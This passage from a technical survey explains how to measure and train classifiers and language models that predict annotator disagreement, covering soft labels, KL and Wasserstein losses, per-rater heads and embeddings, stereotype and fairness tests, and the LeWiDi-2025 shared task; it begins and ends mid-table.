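| 0.9 if contested, 1 if unanimous | 0.47 | 0 | 0.28 | 1 |

The last model is the only one that has learned where people disagree, yet predicting two-thirds for every reply gives a slightly lower average Manhattan distance. Two-thirds is the median share in this example, and no constant prediction can give a lower average distance than the median. Bazaid and Zubiaga use the median from their training data as a baseline that any useful model should beat.

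The same thing happens with real data. Kohli tested *label smoothing*, which trains a model on majority labels but spreads a fixed share of the probability evenly across all answers. The task was to judge whether one statement follows from another, with 100 raters per item. Moderate smoothing lowered the average KL divergence from 0.226 to 0.175 but did not make the model better at recognising contested items. Heavy smoothing improved the match on the most contested third of the items and made it much worse on the clearest third.

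Kohli measured recognition by the *correlation between human and model entropy*, which is the Pearson correlation, across all items, between the entropy of the raters' labels and the entropy of the model's prediction. A high value means the model is more uncertain where people disagree more. If a model makes the same prediction for every item, the correlation is undefined because the model's entropy never changes.

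This correlation can't replace a distance measure either. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar correlation, based on the variance p(1 − p), where p is the share of raters who say yes, and shows how it can fail. If 40% and 50% of raters say yes to two items and the model predicts 10% and 20%, the correlation is perfect but both predictions are far too low. Predicting 80% when the true share is 20% also gives the right variance, even though the answers are reversed.

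The model can also mark each item as contested or not, and these marks can be evaluated with an F1 score. F1 combines the share of items marked as contested that are contested with the share of contested items that the model finds. But marking everything as contested gives an F1 of 0.75 on the ten replies. Bazaid and Zubiaga therefore compare each F1 score with the score from marking everything as contested, and also report how many items the model marked as contested.

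All these results depend on how many people rated the test items. Kohli drew small panels from the 100 raters and compared each panel's entropy with that of the full group. The correlation was 0.44 for panels of three, 0.74 for ten and 0.85 for twenty. Even a model that perfectly reproduced the views of all 100 raters would therefore score only about 0.44 against panels of three. Scores from panels of different sizes are not comparable, and a low correlation with a small panel doesn't prove that the model is bad.

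Small panels also separate contested items from unanimous ones less reliably, because they can miss real disagreement and one rater's mistake can look like a difference of opinion. Ni and colleagues reduced the risk from such mistakes by using a separate test set of items on which at least two raters, and at least a third of all the raters, disagreed with the majority.

### When the prompt names a group

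The simplest test of demographic prompting is whether it helps. Let q_g be the distribution of real ratings from group g, p_g the model's prediction when the prompt names that group, and p_0 its prediction when the prompt names no group. Occhipinti and colleagues measure the *change in match* as

Δs = s(p_g, q_g) − s(p_0, q_g)

where s is the similarity score defined above. A positive value means that naming the group brought the model closer to its real ratings.

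A positive value doesn't rule out stereotyping, as one example shows. Four men and four women used a five-point scale to rate how offensive an angry Reddit comment about abortion laws was. Two of the women chose the lowest rating, one the middle and one the highest. When its prompt named no group, a large Llama model put most of its probability on the third and fourth points. When told to answer as a woman, it put 84% on "not offensive at all". Its similarity to the women's ratings rose slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67, even though its output now showed near agreement where the women had been divided.

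The score also favours vague predictions when the real ratings are widely spread. Giving each of the five possible ratings the same probability would score 0.85 against these women's ratings, far better than the model did. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore also check *mode accuracy*, how often the model's most likely rating is the group's most common one. Mode accuracy doesn't depend on spread, which avoids this problem but also means it can't show that the model has erased a minority within the group.

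A second test compares the *model's shift* with the real *group deviation*, after converting the ratings to numbers from 0 to 1:

group deviation = average rating of group g − average rating of all raters

model shift = model's average with g named − model's average with no group named

If the model represents a group faithfully, naming the group should shift the model's scores by about as much as the group's own scores differ from the overall average. A shift in the right direction that is much too large exaggerates a real difference, and a large shift for a group that doesn't deviate from the average creates a false one. For example, Black raters' offensiveness scores were 0.052 above the overall average, while naming the group raised instruction-tuned models' scores by 0.080.

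This comparison assumes that the model starts at the average of all raters, which is often untrue. The men and women who rated the Reddit comment had the same average, 0.375, so neither group deviated from the overall average. The model's average was 0.62 with no group named, 0.36 as a man and 0.05 as a woman. Its shift as a man looks like an error because the men's real deviation was zero, but that shift brought the model almost exactly to the men's real average. Comparing the two groups directly avoids this problem because the starting point cancels out. The model rated the comment 0.31 lower as a woman than as a man, while the real difference was zero. One comment with four raters per group proves little, so a builder would average such gaps over many items.

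Averages can also hide errors on individual items. Suppose a group rates jokes about itself as more offensive than other people do, but rates all other jokes the same. A model that slightly raises the group's predicted rating for every joke could match the average difference and still be wrong about nearly every joke. Both tests also treat the group's real ratings as the standard, so neither can detect prejudice in those ratings.

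### When the text names a group

A different test leaves the imagined rater alone and changes the group mentioned in the text. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, found that a model for detecting toxic comments gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. To measure this, they replace the identity word in a text x with others from a list and average the change in the model's score f over the swapped versions x′:

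gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)|

The gap for this pair is 0.96. In a model that predicts soft labels, f can be the predicted share of raters who would call the text offensive.

A gap between the two versions' scores is a fault only if they deserve the same score. Garg and colleagues contrast "That's so gay" with "That's so straight". People often use the former as an insult but not the latter, so equal scores would be wrong. Such *asymmetric* pairs are common in jokes about groups, because many of these jokes rely on a stereotype that makes no sense about anyone else. Garg and colleagues expected fewer asymmetric pairs among comments that raters had called nontoxic, so they concentrated on those comments. They also used artificial sentences whose toxicity depends on the words other than the identity term.

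*Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* (2020) filters the pairs automatically, keeping a swap only if the language model GPT-2 rates the new sentence at least as likely as the original. If swapping the group makes a sentence less likely, the original probably depended on an association with that group. The filter removes much of the text in which stereotypes appear, so a small gap on the remaining pairs doesn't show how the model being tested handles a stereotyped joke. For those jokes, the builder can ask people to rate both versions and compare the change in their ratings with the change in the model's, although the raters' prejudices may affect the result.

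The test also covers only the words on its list, so it misses text that reveals a group through dialect without naming it. Replacing one word can produce an unnatural sentence, as when "Christians go to church" becomes "Jews go to church." Because the formula ignores the sign of each difference, it doesn't show which group the model scores higher. The gap can also be zero when the model is equally wrong about every group.

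### Counting stereotypes in generated text

For a model that writes jokes, the obvious measure is the *stereotype rate*, the share of its outputs that contain a stereotype. This rate depends heavily on the prompts. In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) asked six language models to complete 10,000 joke openings. The openings were neutral but came from Reddit jokes that a classifier had marked as stereotyped. The classifier found stereotypes in 55% of the completed jokes, but this figure doesn't apply to jokes in general because the openings were chosen for their risk.

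The stereotype rate also depends on the detector. Dogra and colleagues scored the same jokes with trained classifiers and with a language model as a judge. The two methods gave similar stereotype rates, 55% and 58%, though they may not have flagged the same jokes. Their toxicity rates differed widely, at 71% and 35%. A change in the rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the detector stayed the same.

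Human raters are a better standard, but they don't fully agree either. In *How Do People Challenge Racial Stereotypes Online?* (2026), three people labelled 50 examples for stereotypes and reached a kappa of 0.73 while the researchers refined the guidelines over several rounds. *How Agents Represent Humans* (2026) compares GPT-5.1's labels with the majority label of three students on posts that AI agents wrote on a social network. Agreement was 0.90 on whether a post asserted a stereotype, but 0.76 on what the stereotype was mainly about. Jokes are probably harder to label, because they often hint at a stereotype without asserting it.

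Automatic detectors also have trouble with context. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) reports a high rate of false alarms, partly because its detector misreads negated stereotypes. Such a detector could flag "It's nonsense that women can't drive" as a stereotype about women.

False alarms matter most when real stereotypes are rare. Suppose that 5% of a model's jokes contain one, and that the detector catches 90% of these but also flags 10% of the harmless jokes. It will flag 14% of all jokes, and about two-thirds of the flagged ones will be harmless. If the builder then halves the true rate to 2.5%, the measured rate falls only to 12%, which makes a large improvement look small. A correction similar to the one for raters' slips recovers the true rate:

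true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

To use it, the builder needs people to check a sample of both flagged and unflagged jokes of the same kind, since error rates measured on news sentences may not hold for humour.

A detector can also miss stereotypes about groups that its training data didn't cover. *StereoDetect* (2025) defines a stereotype as a generalisation that society widely holds about a particular group, so a detector can't identify one from grammar alone. "All of them are lazy" is a generalisation whoever "they" are, but it is a stereotype only if people commonly believe it about that group. The paper proposes first checking which group a sentence is about, and leaving the sentence unclassified if the training data lacked that group. The builder should report those sentences as unchecked, because counting them as harmless would make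 the model look safest for the groups that the detector's training data covered least.

A model can also lower its stereotype rate by no longer joking about people. To detect this, a builder can report, for each social group, how many outputs mention the group and what share of those outputs contain a stereotype.

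## Training on the distribution of labels

Most text classifiers compute a score z_k, called a *logit*, for each possible label k and turn the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

q_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Soft-label training keeps this classifier and changes only its target. With hard labels, the target is 1 for the majority label and 0 for every other label. With soft labels, the target is the share p_k of raters who chose each label, and training minimises the cross-entropy

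L = −Σ_k p_k log q_k

Cross-entropy is a poor score because it includes the entropy of the raters' own labels, but this does no harm in training. That entropy doesn't depend on the model's predictions, so lowering the cross-entropy lowers the KL divergence by the same amount.

Training adjusts each logit according to the gradient of the loss. Because log q_k = z_k − log Σ_j exp(z_j) and the shares p_k add up to 1, the loss equals

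L = −Σ_k p_k z_k + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

and its derivative with respect to z_k is

q_k − p_k

So the gradient is the prediction minus the target. Training lowers the logit of any label with too much predicted probability, raises the logit of any label with too little, and stops when the two distributions match.

Three of five raters called the reply about the late-night report sarcastic, so the target is (0.6, 0.4). Predicting exactly that split gives a loss of 0.673, the lowest possible for this target. Predicting (0.95, 0.05) gives a loss of 1.229, and the gradient of (0.35, −0.35) pushes the model back towards the raters' split. With the hard label, the target is (1, 0), so the same overconfident prediction gives a loss of only 0.05, and the gradient pushes the model even closer to certainty.

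Hard labels also distort what a model learns about whole types of reply. Suppose that 60% of people hear sarcasm in a certain type of reply. If five random raters label each example, the majority will say "sarcastic" for 68% of the examples, and with 101 raters, for 98%. A model trained on these majority labels will learn a probability of sarcasm of 0.68 or 0.98, so adding raters makes its estimate worse. The average soft label is 0.6 with either number of raters.

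### Why the direction of the divergence matters

The ordinary KL divergence is also called *forward* KL, to distinguish it from reverse KL. If a model can match the raters' distribution exactly, minimizing either gives the same solution, as *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021) notes for reinforcement learning. Otherwise, the solutions differ.

A text classifier that cannot tell two replies apart has to make the same prediction for both, even if all five raters hear sarcasm in one and only three hear it in the other. Total forward KL is lowest when the predicted probability of sarcasm is 0.8, the average of 1 and 0.6, which leaves some probability for the two dissenters' label. Reverse KL is infinite whenever a prediction gives any probability to a label that no rater chose. Because no rater dissented on the first reply, the prediction for both must be (1, 0), which leaves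 no probability for the dissenters' label on the second.

The usual textbook illustration fits a bell curve to data with two peaks. Minimizing forward KL produces a wide curve that covers both peaks, while minimizing reverse KL produces a narrow curve on one of them (*Variational f-divergence Minimization* (2019) shows both). If half the raters choose 1 on a sarcasm scale and half choose 6, a model limited to one peak would spread its probability over the whole scale under forward KL and concentrate it near either 1 or 6 under reverse KL. A softmax classifier can produce two peaks, so it doesn't have this limit.

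Reverse KL can also leave a model stuck. Its gradient, which *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) derives, is

q_k (s_k − Σ_j q_j s_j), where s_k = log(q_k / p_k)

The factor q_k makes the gradient of reverse KL tiny for a label to which the model gives almost no probability. If a model predicts 0.999 for the reply about the report, the gradient is 0.399 for forward KL and 0.0065 for reverse KL. Training with reverse KL will therefore be very slow to correct a model that starts out giving almost no probability to the minority's label.

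### Feeding the target one label at a time

A model can learn the same distribution from single labels. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) compares two ways of doing this. *Label sampling* draws one label for each item from its soft label at the start of every epoch (one pass through the training data). The reply about the report would count as "sarcastic" in about 60% of epochs and as "not sarcastic" in the rest. *Vote cycling*, which the paper calls "multipass", shuffles an item's actual votes once and then uses the next vote in each epoch. If an item has five votes, the cycle restarts after five epochs.

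Sampling has the same expected loss as soft-label training. The loss for a single label y is −log q_y, and label k comes up with probability p_k, so the average loss is

Σ_k p_k (−log q_k)

which is the soft-label cross-entropy. For the prediction (0.95, 0.05), a draw of "sarcastic" costs 0.051 and a draw of "not sarcastic" costs 2.996. Weighted by 0.6 and 0.4, these average 1.229, as before. The gradients also average to prediction minus target.

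Sampling makes the individual steps noisier, however. It increases the expected squared length of the gradient by 1 − Σ_k p_k², which is 0.48 for a three-to-two split and 0 for a unanimous item, so all the extra noise falls on contested items.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested these methods on 10,000 small photographs that people had sorted into ten categories, with about 50 labels per image. They trained an image classifier on 80% of the photographs and measured its cross-entropy against the human labels on the rest. Label sampling (0.505) and soft labels (0.510), both of which use the full distributions, did not clearly differ, while majority labels did much worse (0.728).

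To imitate smaller panels, they drew 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes per image from the full distributions. Single labels did better at every panel size. With ten votes, vote cycling scored 0.537 and soft labels 0.579. The gains tended to be larger for images whose sampled votes misrepresented the full distribution, but the correlation was weak. Perhaps a changing target is harder to memorise, which would stop the model from overfitting to chance variation in a small panel's votes.

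The advantage remains uncertain. It appeared in all 12 comparisons, but with only five runs per setting, none could have reached statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The soft-label score also worsened from 0.539 with 25 votes to 0.563 with 50, although more votes should help. Chance differences between settings may therefore be nearly as large as the advantage, even though both methods used the same data splits in each comparison.

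The test also used only images, and its small panels were random draws from one distribution, whereas real raters of sarcasm each label many items and have lasting habits, such as calling nearly everything sarcastic. Still, the results give a builder no reason to avoid single labels, which work with any software that accepts one label per item. But the builder has to resample the labels often, because when Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept them fixed for 50 epochs, the cross-entropy rose from 0.503 to 0.669.

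Another option is to enter every vote as a separate training example. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes a large 2025 comparison in which this method and soft labels did better than more complicated methods. Entering every vote separately gives more weight to items with more votes. In MultiPICo, where each reply has 2 to 21 labels, some replies would count ten times as much as others. Vote cycling avoids this because each item appears once per epoch.

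### What soft labels improve

Singh and colleagues compared soft and hard labels on three datasets. In one, 100 raters per item judged whether one statement follows from another. In another, about seven raters per item scored the politeness of a text. The third contained 1,103 of the photographs that Gheibi and Ghazizadeh used, selected to cover a wide range of disagreement. Singh and colleagues trained only a small classifier on top of a fixed language or image model, and ran each setting ten times.

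| Dataset | KL, hard labels | KL, soft labels | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement pairs | 0.367 | 0.319 | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| Politeness | 0.430 | 0.361 | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Photographs | 0.596 | 0.406 | 78.5% | 78.1% |

Soft labels lowered the KL divergence on all three datasets, by 32% for the photographs and by 13% and 16% for the two text datasets. The average reduction is about 20%. Singh and colleagues report it as 32%, which is the figure for the photographs alone. Soft labels also raised accuracy on the statement pairs, but made no significant difference to accuracy on the other two datasets.

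The models also became better at predicting disagreement. The correlation between human and model entropy rose from 0.13 to 0.28 on the statement pairs and from 0.35 to 0.49 on the photographs. A correlation of 0.28 is still weak, even with 100 raters per item.

Results for irony also favour soft labels, with one exception. *Perspectives in Play* reports that training on soft labels from the irony corpus EPIC brought two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, much closer to the human distribution and raised their macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "ironic" and "not ironic". BERT's accuracy rose from 71% to 74%, but RoBERTa's fell from 79% to 74%. The researchers created the soft labels by passing the votes through a softmax. If applied to raw vote counts, this would turn a three-to-two split into 0.73 and 0.27, rather than the plain vote shares of 0.6 and 0.4.

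### Closer on contested comments, further off on unanimous ones

Bazaid and Zubiaga looked at contested and unanimous items separately. Their dataset, MuDAS, contains 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled the comments in that dialect as sexist or not, and disagreed on 34% of comments overall. The researchers trained two Arabic language models, MARBERT and AraBERT, on majority labels, on soft labels, and on individual raters' labels with a separate output for each rater. They did this for each dialect and for all three combined, which gave eight combinations of model and test set.

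The training target barely affected how well the models predicted the majority label. Averaged over both models and the three separate dialects, macro-F1 was between 0.751 and 0.755 for all three targets. The average Manhattan distance fell from 0.508 with majority labels to 0.486 with soft labels and 0.470 with individual labels. However, the change was statistically clear in only five of the 16 comparisons with majority labels, and in one of those five the distance increased.

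Training on soft labels moved predictions closer to the raters on contested comments in seven of the eight combinations, and further from them on unanimous comments in six. Bazaid and Zubiaga attribute this to predictions generally drifting towards the middle. A model that predicts 0.8 wherever it would have predicted 0.97 gets closer to raters who are split and further from raters who agree.

The effect of training on individual labels varied between test sets. The low average distance of the model trained this way may be partly due to how Bazaid and Zubiaga combined its three outputs. They counted how many predicted "sexist" instead of averaging the probabilities, so the model could match a unanimous panel exactly. The soft-label model had a small error in such cases whenever its probability fell slightly short of certainty.

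None of the models was good at finding the contested comments. The best AUROC was 0.672, for AraBERT trained on individual Saudi raters' labels. A baseline that uses only word counts and majority labels scored about 0.6. Training on soft labels worked better than training on majority labels in seven of the eight combinations, but by 0.039 at most. AraBERT trained on soft labels would have marked 56% of the Egyptian comments as contested, but only 25% were.

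With panels of three, chance and slips also make it harder to tell contested comments from unanimous ones. Bazaid and Zubiaga's raters repeated their earlier label on 93% of the comments they saw twice, which implies that about 3% of labels were slips. At that rate, about one in ten comments on which all three raters really agree will look contested, so even a perfect model would score well below 1. The models may have learned more about disagreement than their low scores suggest, but a builder still couldn't use these models to pick out comments for human review.

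### How the two sets of results fit together

Part of the contrast comes from the choice of measure. Suppose three raters vote two to one for "sexist" on a third of comments and unanimously for "sexist" on the rest. One model predicts 0.97 for every comment, and another predicts 0.8.

| Measure | Prediction | Contested | Unanimous | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.205 |
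| KL divergence | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.165 |
| Manhattan distance | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Manhattan distance | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Neither model can distinguish contested comments from unanimous ones. Yet the less confident model has an average KL divergence about a fifth lower, even though its Manhattan distance is worse. Soft labels reduced KL divergence by the same amount on average for Singh and colleagues. A lower KL divergence can therefore come entirely from lower confidence, as it did in Kohli's test of label smoothing.

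Singh and colleagues' gains can't all be of this kind, because the correlation with human entropy also rose. Two of their datasets had 50 or 100 raters per item, which gave their models more to learn from. All three datasets also contained a lot of disagreement, whereas two-thirds of the MuDAS comments were unanimous, and cautious predictions score well more often when raters disagree. Across the studies, soft labels made models less overconfident and slightly better at recognising disagreement, but only Bazaid and Zubiaga measured how much performance drops on unanimous items.

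Soft labels can avoid this drawback with about six raters per item. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, collected new judgements of handwritten digits, about six sets per image. They compared soft labels with majority labels from the same raters, so corrected labelling mistakes could not explain the difference. With the most capable of their three networks, soft labels cut the KL divergence on contested digits from 1.66 to 0.67 and left it almost unchanged on unanimous ones, at 0.18.

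A digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 looks ambiguous, so a model can learn from its shape when to be unsure. But a comment about women's duties may read just like one that nobody disputes, because the disagreement depends on who is reading. Pavlovic and colleagues warn against assuming that their results hold for language. Developers can test whether a model has learned which items people disagree about by comparing soft-label and hard-label models on contested and unanimous items separately. If the soft-label model does worse than the hard-label model on the unanimous items, it has probably become less confident overall without learning which items are contested.

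### Losses for ordered scales

Cross-entropy, like KL divergence, ignores the order of the labels. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) instead trained RoBERTa on the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus to minimise the *cumulative absolute distance*. For ordered labels like these, this equals the Wasserstein distance that the LeWiDi-2025 competition used for scoring.

The model reached a Wasserstein distance of 0.800, compared with 1.169 for a baseline that always predicts the most frequent label. Another order-aware loss gave 0.831. Since the team didn't report results for a cross-entropy model on this corpus, the experiment doesn't show how much accounting for the order of the labels helped.

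When each item has few raters, training on absolute distances can make a model miss uncommon ratings. Cross-entropy leads a model towards the average share among similar items, but an absolute distance leads it towards the median. Suppose 15% of people would rate a certain type of reply 6. In 52% of random panels of four (0.85⁴), nobody will give it a 6, so the median share is 0. A model that minimises the distance will then predict that nobody chooses 6, while one trained with cross-entropy will predict about 15%. An order-aware loss of this kind is therefore safer with larger panels, or in combination with cross-entropy.

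Even with a suitable loss, opposed opinions are hard to predict. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) trained models with Earth Mover's Distance and found a moderate correlation between the predicted and real spread of ratings. The models were least accurate on items where raters took opposite sides, and they often underestimated how opposed the ratings were.

### Targets that record uncertainty

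A soft label of 0.6 doesn't show how many raters produced it or how confident they were. With three raters, as in Jimoh and colleagues' Yorùbá sarcasm dataset, a soft label can take only four values. Asking raters how confident they are adds information without requiring more raters, and *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) used such answers to build soft labels from a small pool of raters.

*Subjective Logic Encodings* (Vasilakes, Zerva and Ananiadou, 2025) replaces the soft label with a distribution over possible soft labels. It represents each judgement by a *belief* b_k in each label and an *uncertainty* u, where the beliefs and the uncertainty sum to 1. A rater who says "sarcastic" with an uncertainty of 0.2 has a belief of 0.8 in that label and 0 in the other. If the rater is only 50% reliable, the belief falls to 0.4 and the uncertainty rises to 0.6.

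These numbers define a *Dirichlet distribution*, which says how plausible each possible soft label is. With K labels and no prior preference among them, its parameters are

α_k = 2b_k / u + 1

The expected share of label k is α_k divided by the sum of all the parameters. The term 2b_k / u acts as a count of evidence for label k, and combining raters adds their counts. If three raters say "sarcastic" and two say "not sarcastic", all with an uncertainty of 0.2 and full reliability, the parameters are 25 and 17. The expected share of "sarcastic" is then 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Fifty raters who split in the same proportions give almost the same share, but the standard deviation falls to 0.02.

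However, the encoding measures the raters' doubts, not the error that comes from a small panel. A fully certain rater has an uncertainty of 0 and counts as infinite evidence. Without information on confidence or reliability, the target is thus an ordinary soft label, and five raters look as conclusive as five hundred. To make the target reflect the panel's size, a builder can set every rater's uncertainty to two-thirds, so that each vote counts as one observation. Five raters who split three to two then give parameters of 4 and 3, an expected share of 0.57 and a standard deviation of 0.17.

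Vasilakes and colleagues tested the method first on simulated raters whose confidence and reliability they knew. When reliability varied, the encodings recovered the true distributions much better than plain vote shares did, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL) of 0.13 instead of 0.31. Much of this advantage comes from knowing each rater's reliability, because removing unreliable raters lowered the divergence for plain vote shares to 0.18.

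Of the four real datasets tested, the encodings matched human labels slightly better than soft-label cross-entropy on medical sentences (a divergence of 0.120 versus 0.127). They did slightly worse on the other three, including abusive messages to chatbots (0.078 versus 0.072). None of the datasets recorded both the raters' confidence and their reliability, so the method has not been tested with all the information it can use. Until it is, plain soft labels are the more sensible default, and confidence ratings are worth collecting mainly for projects that can't afford more raters.

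## Predicting individual raters

If three of five people label a reply sarcastic, its soft label is 0.6, which doesn't record who those three were. To predict each person's answer, a model needs information about the rater as well as the text. How a model receives this information affects how many labels it needs from each rater and what kinds of differences between raters it can capture.

### One output per rater

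The most direct approach is to train a separate model for each person, but most people supply too few labels for this. According to *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026), Alvarez Nogales and Araque trained separate classifiers on subsets of raters in 2024, and the predictions for individuals were unstable because each person had labelled so few items.

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, had all raters share most of one model. A language model such as BERT acts as the *encoder*, which turns a text x into a list of numbers h(x). Each rater r then has a small output layer of their own, called a *head*, with weights W_r and b_r:

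q_r = softmax(W_r h(x) + b_r)

Training minimises the cross-entropy over the labels that exist, so an item affects only the heads of the people who labelled it:

L = −Σ log q_r(y_ir), over all pairs of an item i and a rater r who labelled it

For the reply about the late-night report, training pushes three heads towards "sarcastic" and two towards "not sarcastic", and all five adjust the shared encoder. Across seven yes-or-no tasks, this design performed as well as or better than training on majority labels.

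Each head still has many parameters to learn from one rater's labels. BERT's standard version represents a text as 768 numbers, so a head for a six-point sarcasm scale has 4,614 parameters. In the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus, raters supply an average of 29 training labels each.

### A vector for each rater

Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, give all raters the same output layer and represent each person by a learned vector f(r), also called an *embedding*. The model adds this vector to the text's vector before computing the logits:

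z = W(h(x) + f(r)) + b

The loss penalises long rater vectors, which keeps the model from overfitting to a few labels. Another term moves two raters' vectors closer together when the raters give a text the same label, and further apart when they give it different labels.

Multiplying out the formula gives W h(x) + W f(r) + b, so with a single linear output layer, a rater's vector adds the same amount to a label's logit for every text. On a yes-or-no question, all raters would rank the texts in the same order, from least to most ironic, and differ only in their threshold for answering yes. That would suit the three Yorùbá speakers who recognised the same signs of sarcasm but required different amounts of evidence. It couldn't capture the difference between someone who laughs at puns and someone who laughs at insults. Separate heads can learn such differences if they have enough labels.

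Mokhberian and colleagues compared the designs by computing an F1 score for each rater and averaging the scores, so that every rater counted equally.

| Dataset | Majority labels | One head per rater | Rater vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 66.8 | 61.9 | 69.7 |
| Irony (EPIC) | 58.6 | 57.3 | 59.7 |
| Toxic tweets | 68.6 | 66.6 | 71.1 |

Averaged over raters, separate heads did worse than a model that ignores who the rater is. They beat that model on all three datasets when all labels were pooled, which gives more weight to people who labelled a lot. Separate heads thus seem to predict prolific raters better but occasional raters worse. Rater vectors had the best average over raters, but on irony their lead over majority labels was smaller than the variation between training runs.

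### DisCo: modelling items and raters together

*Disagreement Matters* (Weerasooriya, Ororbia and colleagues, 2023) presents a model called DisCo, or "Distribution from Context". The model converts the text and the rater's identity into two vectors, joins them and passes the result through several non-linear layers. These layers let a rater's vector matter more for some texts than for others.

DisCo then predicts three distributions at once: the rater's label for this text, the labels everyone gave the text, and the labels the rater gives across all texts. Only the first is necessary, but the other two give the model more to learn from when most text-rater pairs have no label. Removing those two raised the KL divergence from 0.55 to 1.50 on a dataset of offensive posts, although the model did slightly better without them on two questions about job-related posts.

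To predict the distribution for a new text, DisCo makes one prediction for each of the N raters it knows and averages them:

p_k = (1/N) Σ_r q_r,k

Weerasooriya and colleagues compared DisCo with a model that ignores raters and pools the labels of items with similar label patterns. DisCo had the lower KL divergence on three of seven datasets, including the dataset of offensive posts, where raters judged whether the author meant to offend. For a joke that New Zealand got the *Lord of the Rings* films because America was missing two towers, DisCo predicted that 30% of raters would say yes.

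### Groups of raters who agree

Pooling the labels of similar raters is another way to handle raters who have labelled few items. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) measure each pair of raters' agreement on the items both have labelled, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. A standard clustering algorithm then sorts the raters into groups. Each group's majority label becomes the training target for one model or one head, so eleven raters of Nigerian Pidgin tweets need only three models or heads. One of those eleven had labelled 46% of the tweets and another only 4%.

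Belay and colleagues report that clusters outperformed majority labels and individual raters on most of the 15 datasets where they tried clustering. On the Pidgin tweets, the best cluster model reached a macro-F1 of 71.8, against 23.5 for majority labels. Because 55% of those tweets are negative, a model that called every tweet negative would also score roughly 23.5. The majority-label scores for Mozambican Portuguese tweets and English hate speech also match those of a model that always gives the most common answer. These three baselines probably failed to train, so the large gains over them are poor evidence for clustering. On Amharic hate speech, where the baseline worked, heads for clusters scored 72.5, heads for individuals 71.5 and majority labels 71.6.

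The evaluation also compared the combined prediction with the overall majority vote, so it doesn't show whether the clusters captured different points of view. The number of clusters was based on the smallest number of labels on any item, not on how many viewpoints the raters held. The method also needs raters who have labelled the same items. In the sarcasm corpus, each person shares items with only three or five others, so most pairs have no items in common.

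### Showing a language model a rater's past labels

A large language model can predict a rater's label for a new item from the rater's history in its prompt. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) does this with the 12-billion-parameter base version of Google's Gemma 3. The prompt describes the task and the rater's demographics, lists items the rater has already labelled, with their labels, and ends with the new item. With a limit of 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the prompt holds about 29 past labels for the sarcasm corpus and 16 for MultiPICo. The method then reads off the probability the model gives to each possible label.

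Sorensen and Choi first trained the model on more than 40 other datasets with Spectrum Tuning, a method for teaching a model to reproduce varied answers. They then fine-tuned it on the target dataset, using sequences that each contained one rater's labels. The loss covered only the labels, which trained the model to infer a rater's habits from earlier answers.

Ignatev and colleagues (team DeMeVa) used GPT-4o without any training and showed it ten past labels per rater. They compared choosing the items most similar to the new one with choosing a sample that preserved the rater's usual mix of labels. On sarcasm, preserving the mix did better, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.79 compared with 0.84 for similar items. On irony, which has only two labels, similar items did very slightly better.

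GPT-4o often predicted that all raters would agree on items that looked simple. In one such item, a post recalled when people could live on a few small coins, and someone replied "How old are you?" More than half the raters called the reply ironic. Ignatev and colleagues took only the model's most likely answer for each rater, which makes wrong predictions of full agreement more common.

### Turning individual predictions back into a distribution

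The best single guess of a rater's label depends on the error measure. For yes-or-no labels, Sorensen and Choi submitted the more likely answer. For rating scales, they submitted the median, which minimises the expected absolute error. Suppose a rater has a 40% chance of giving a reply a score of 1, a 15% chance each of 2 and 3, and a 10% chance each of 4, 5 and 6. The most likely score is 1, but the median is 2.

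A distribution built from such guesses loses the rare answers, since it ignores this rater's chance of answering 6. Averaging the raters' full probabilities keeps them. Sorensen and Choi used this average for irony. For sarcasm, they mixed it equally with the distribution of single guesses, because the mixture scored better on their development data.

The builder also has to decide whose predictions to average. In the 2025 competition run by Leonardelli and colleagues, teams knew who had labelled each test item and could average over those people. Suppose 40% of the public would hear sarcasm in a reply, but all four of its raters are quick to hear sarcasm. A good model of the public predicts 0.4 and scores badly, while a model of those four raters can predict a share near 1. Closely matching the labels of such panels therefore doesn't prove that a model estimates public opinion well. To estimate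 public opinion, the builder needs to average predictions over a representative sample of raters.

### The 2025 competition

Fifteen teams submitted predictions for up to four datasets. Teams could predict label distributions, individual labels or both. Two of the datasets were the sarcasm corpus and MultiPICo. The other two were much smaller, each with 500 items and the same four raters throughout. One was the inference data from *VariErr NLI*, and the other contained pairs of questions that raters scored from −5 to 5 for how closely the questions paraphrased each other.

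Opt-ICL, Sorensen and Choi's system, came first overall on both targets, and DeMeVa came second. The table shows their scores for sarcasm and irony (lower is better), along with those of two other teams and a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer. McMaster's system is a RoBERTa model that uses raters' demographics, and LPI-RIT's extends DisCo.

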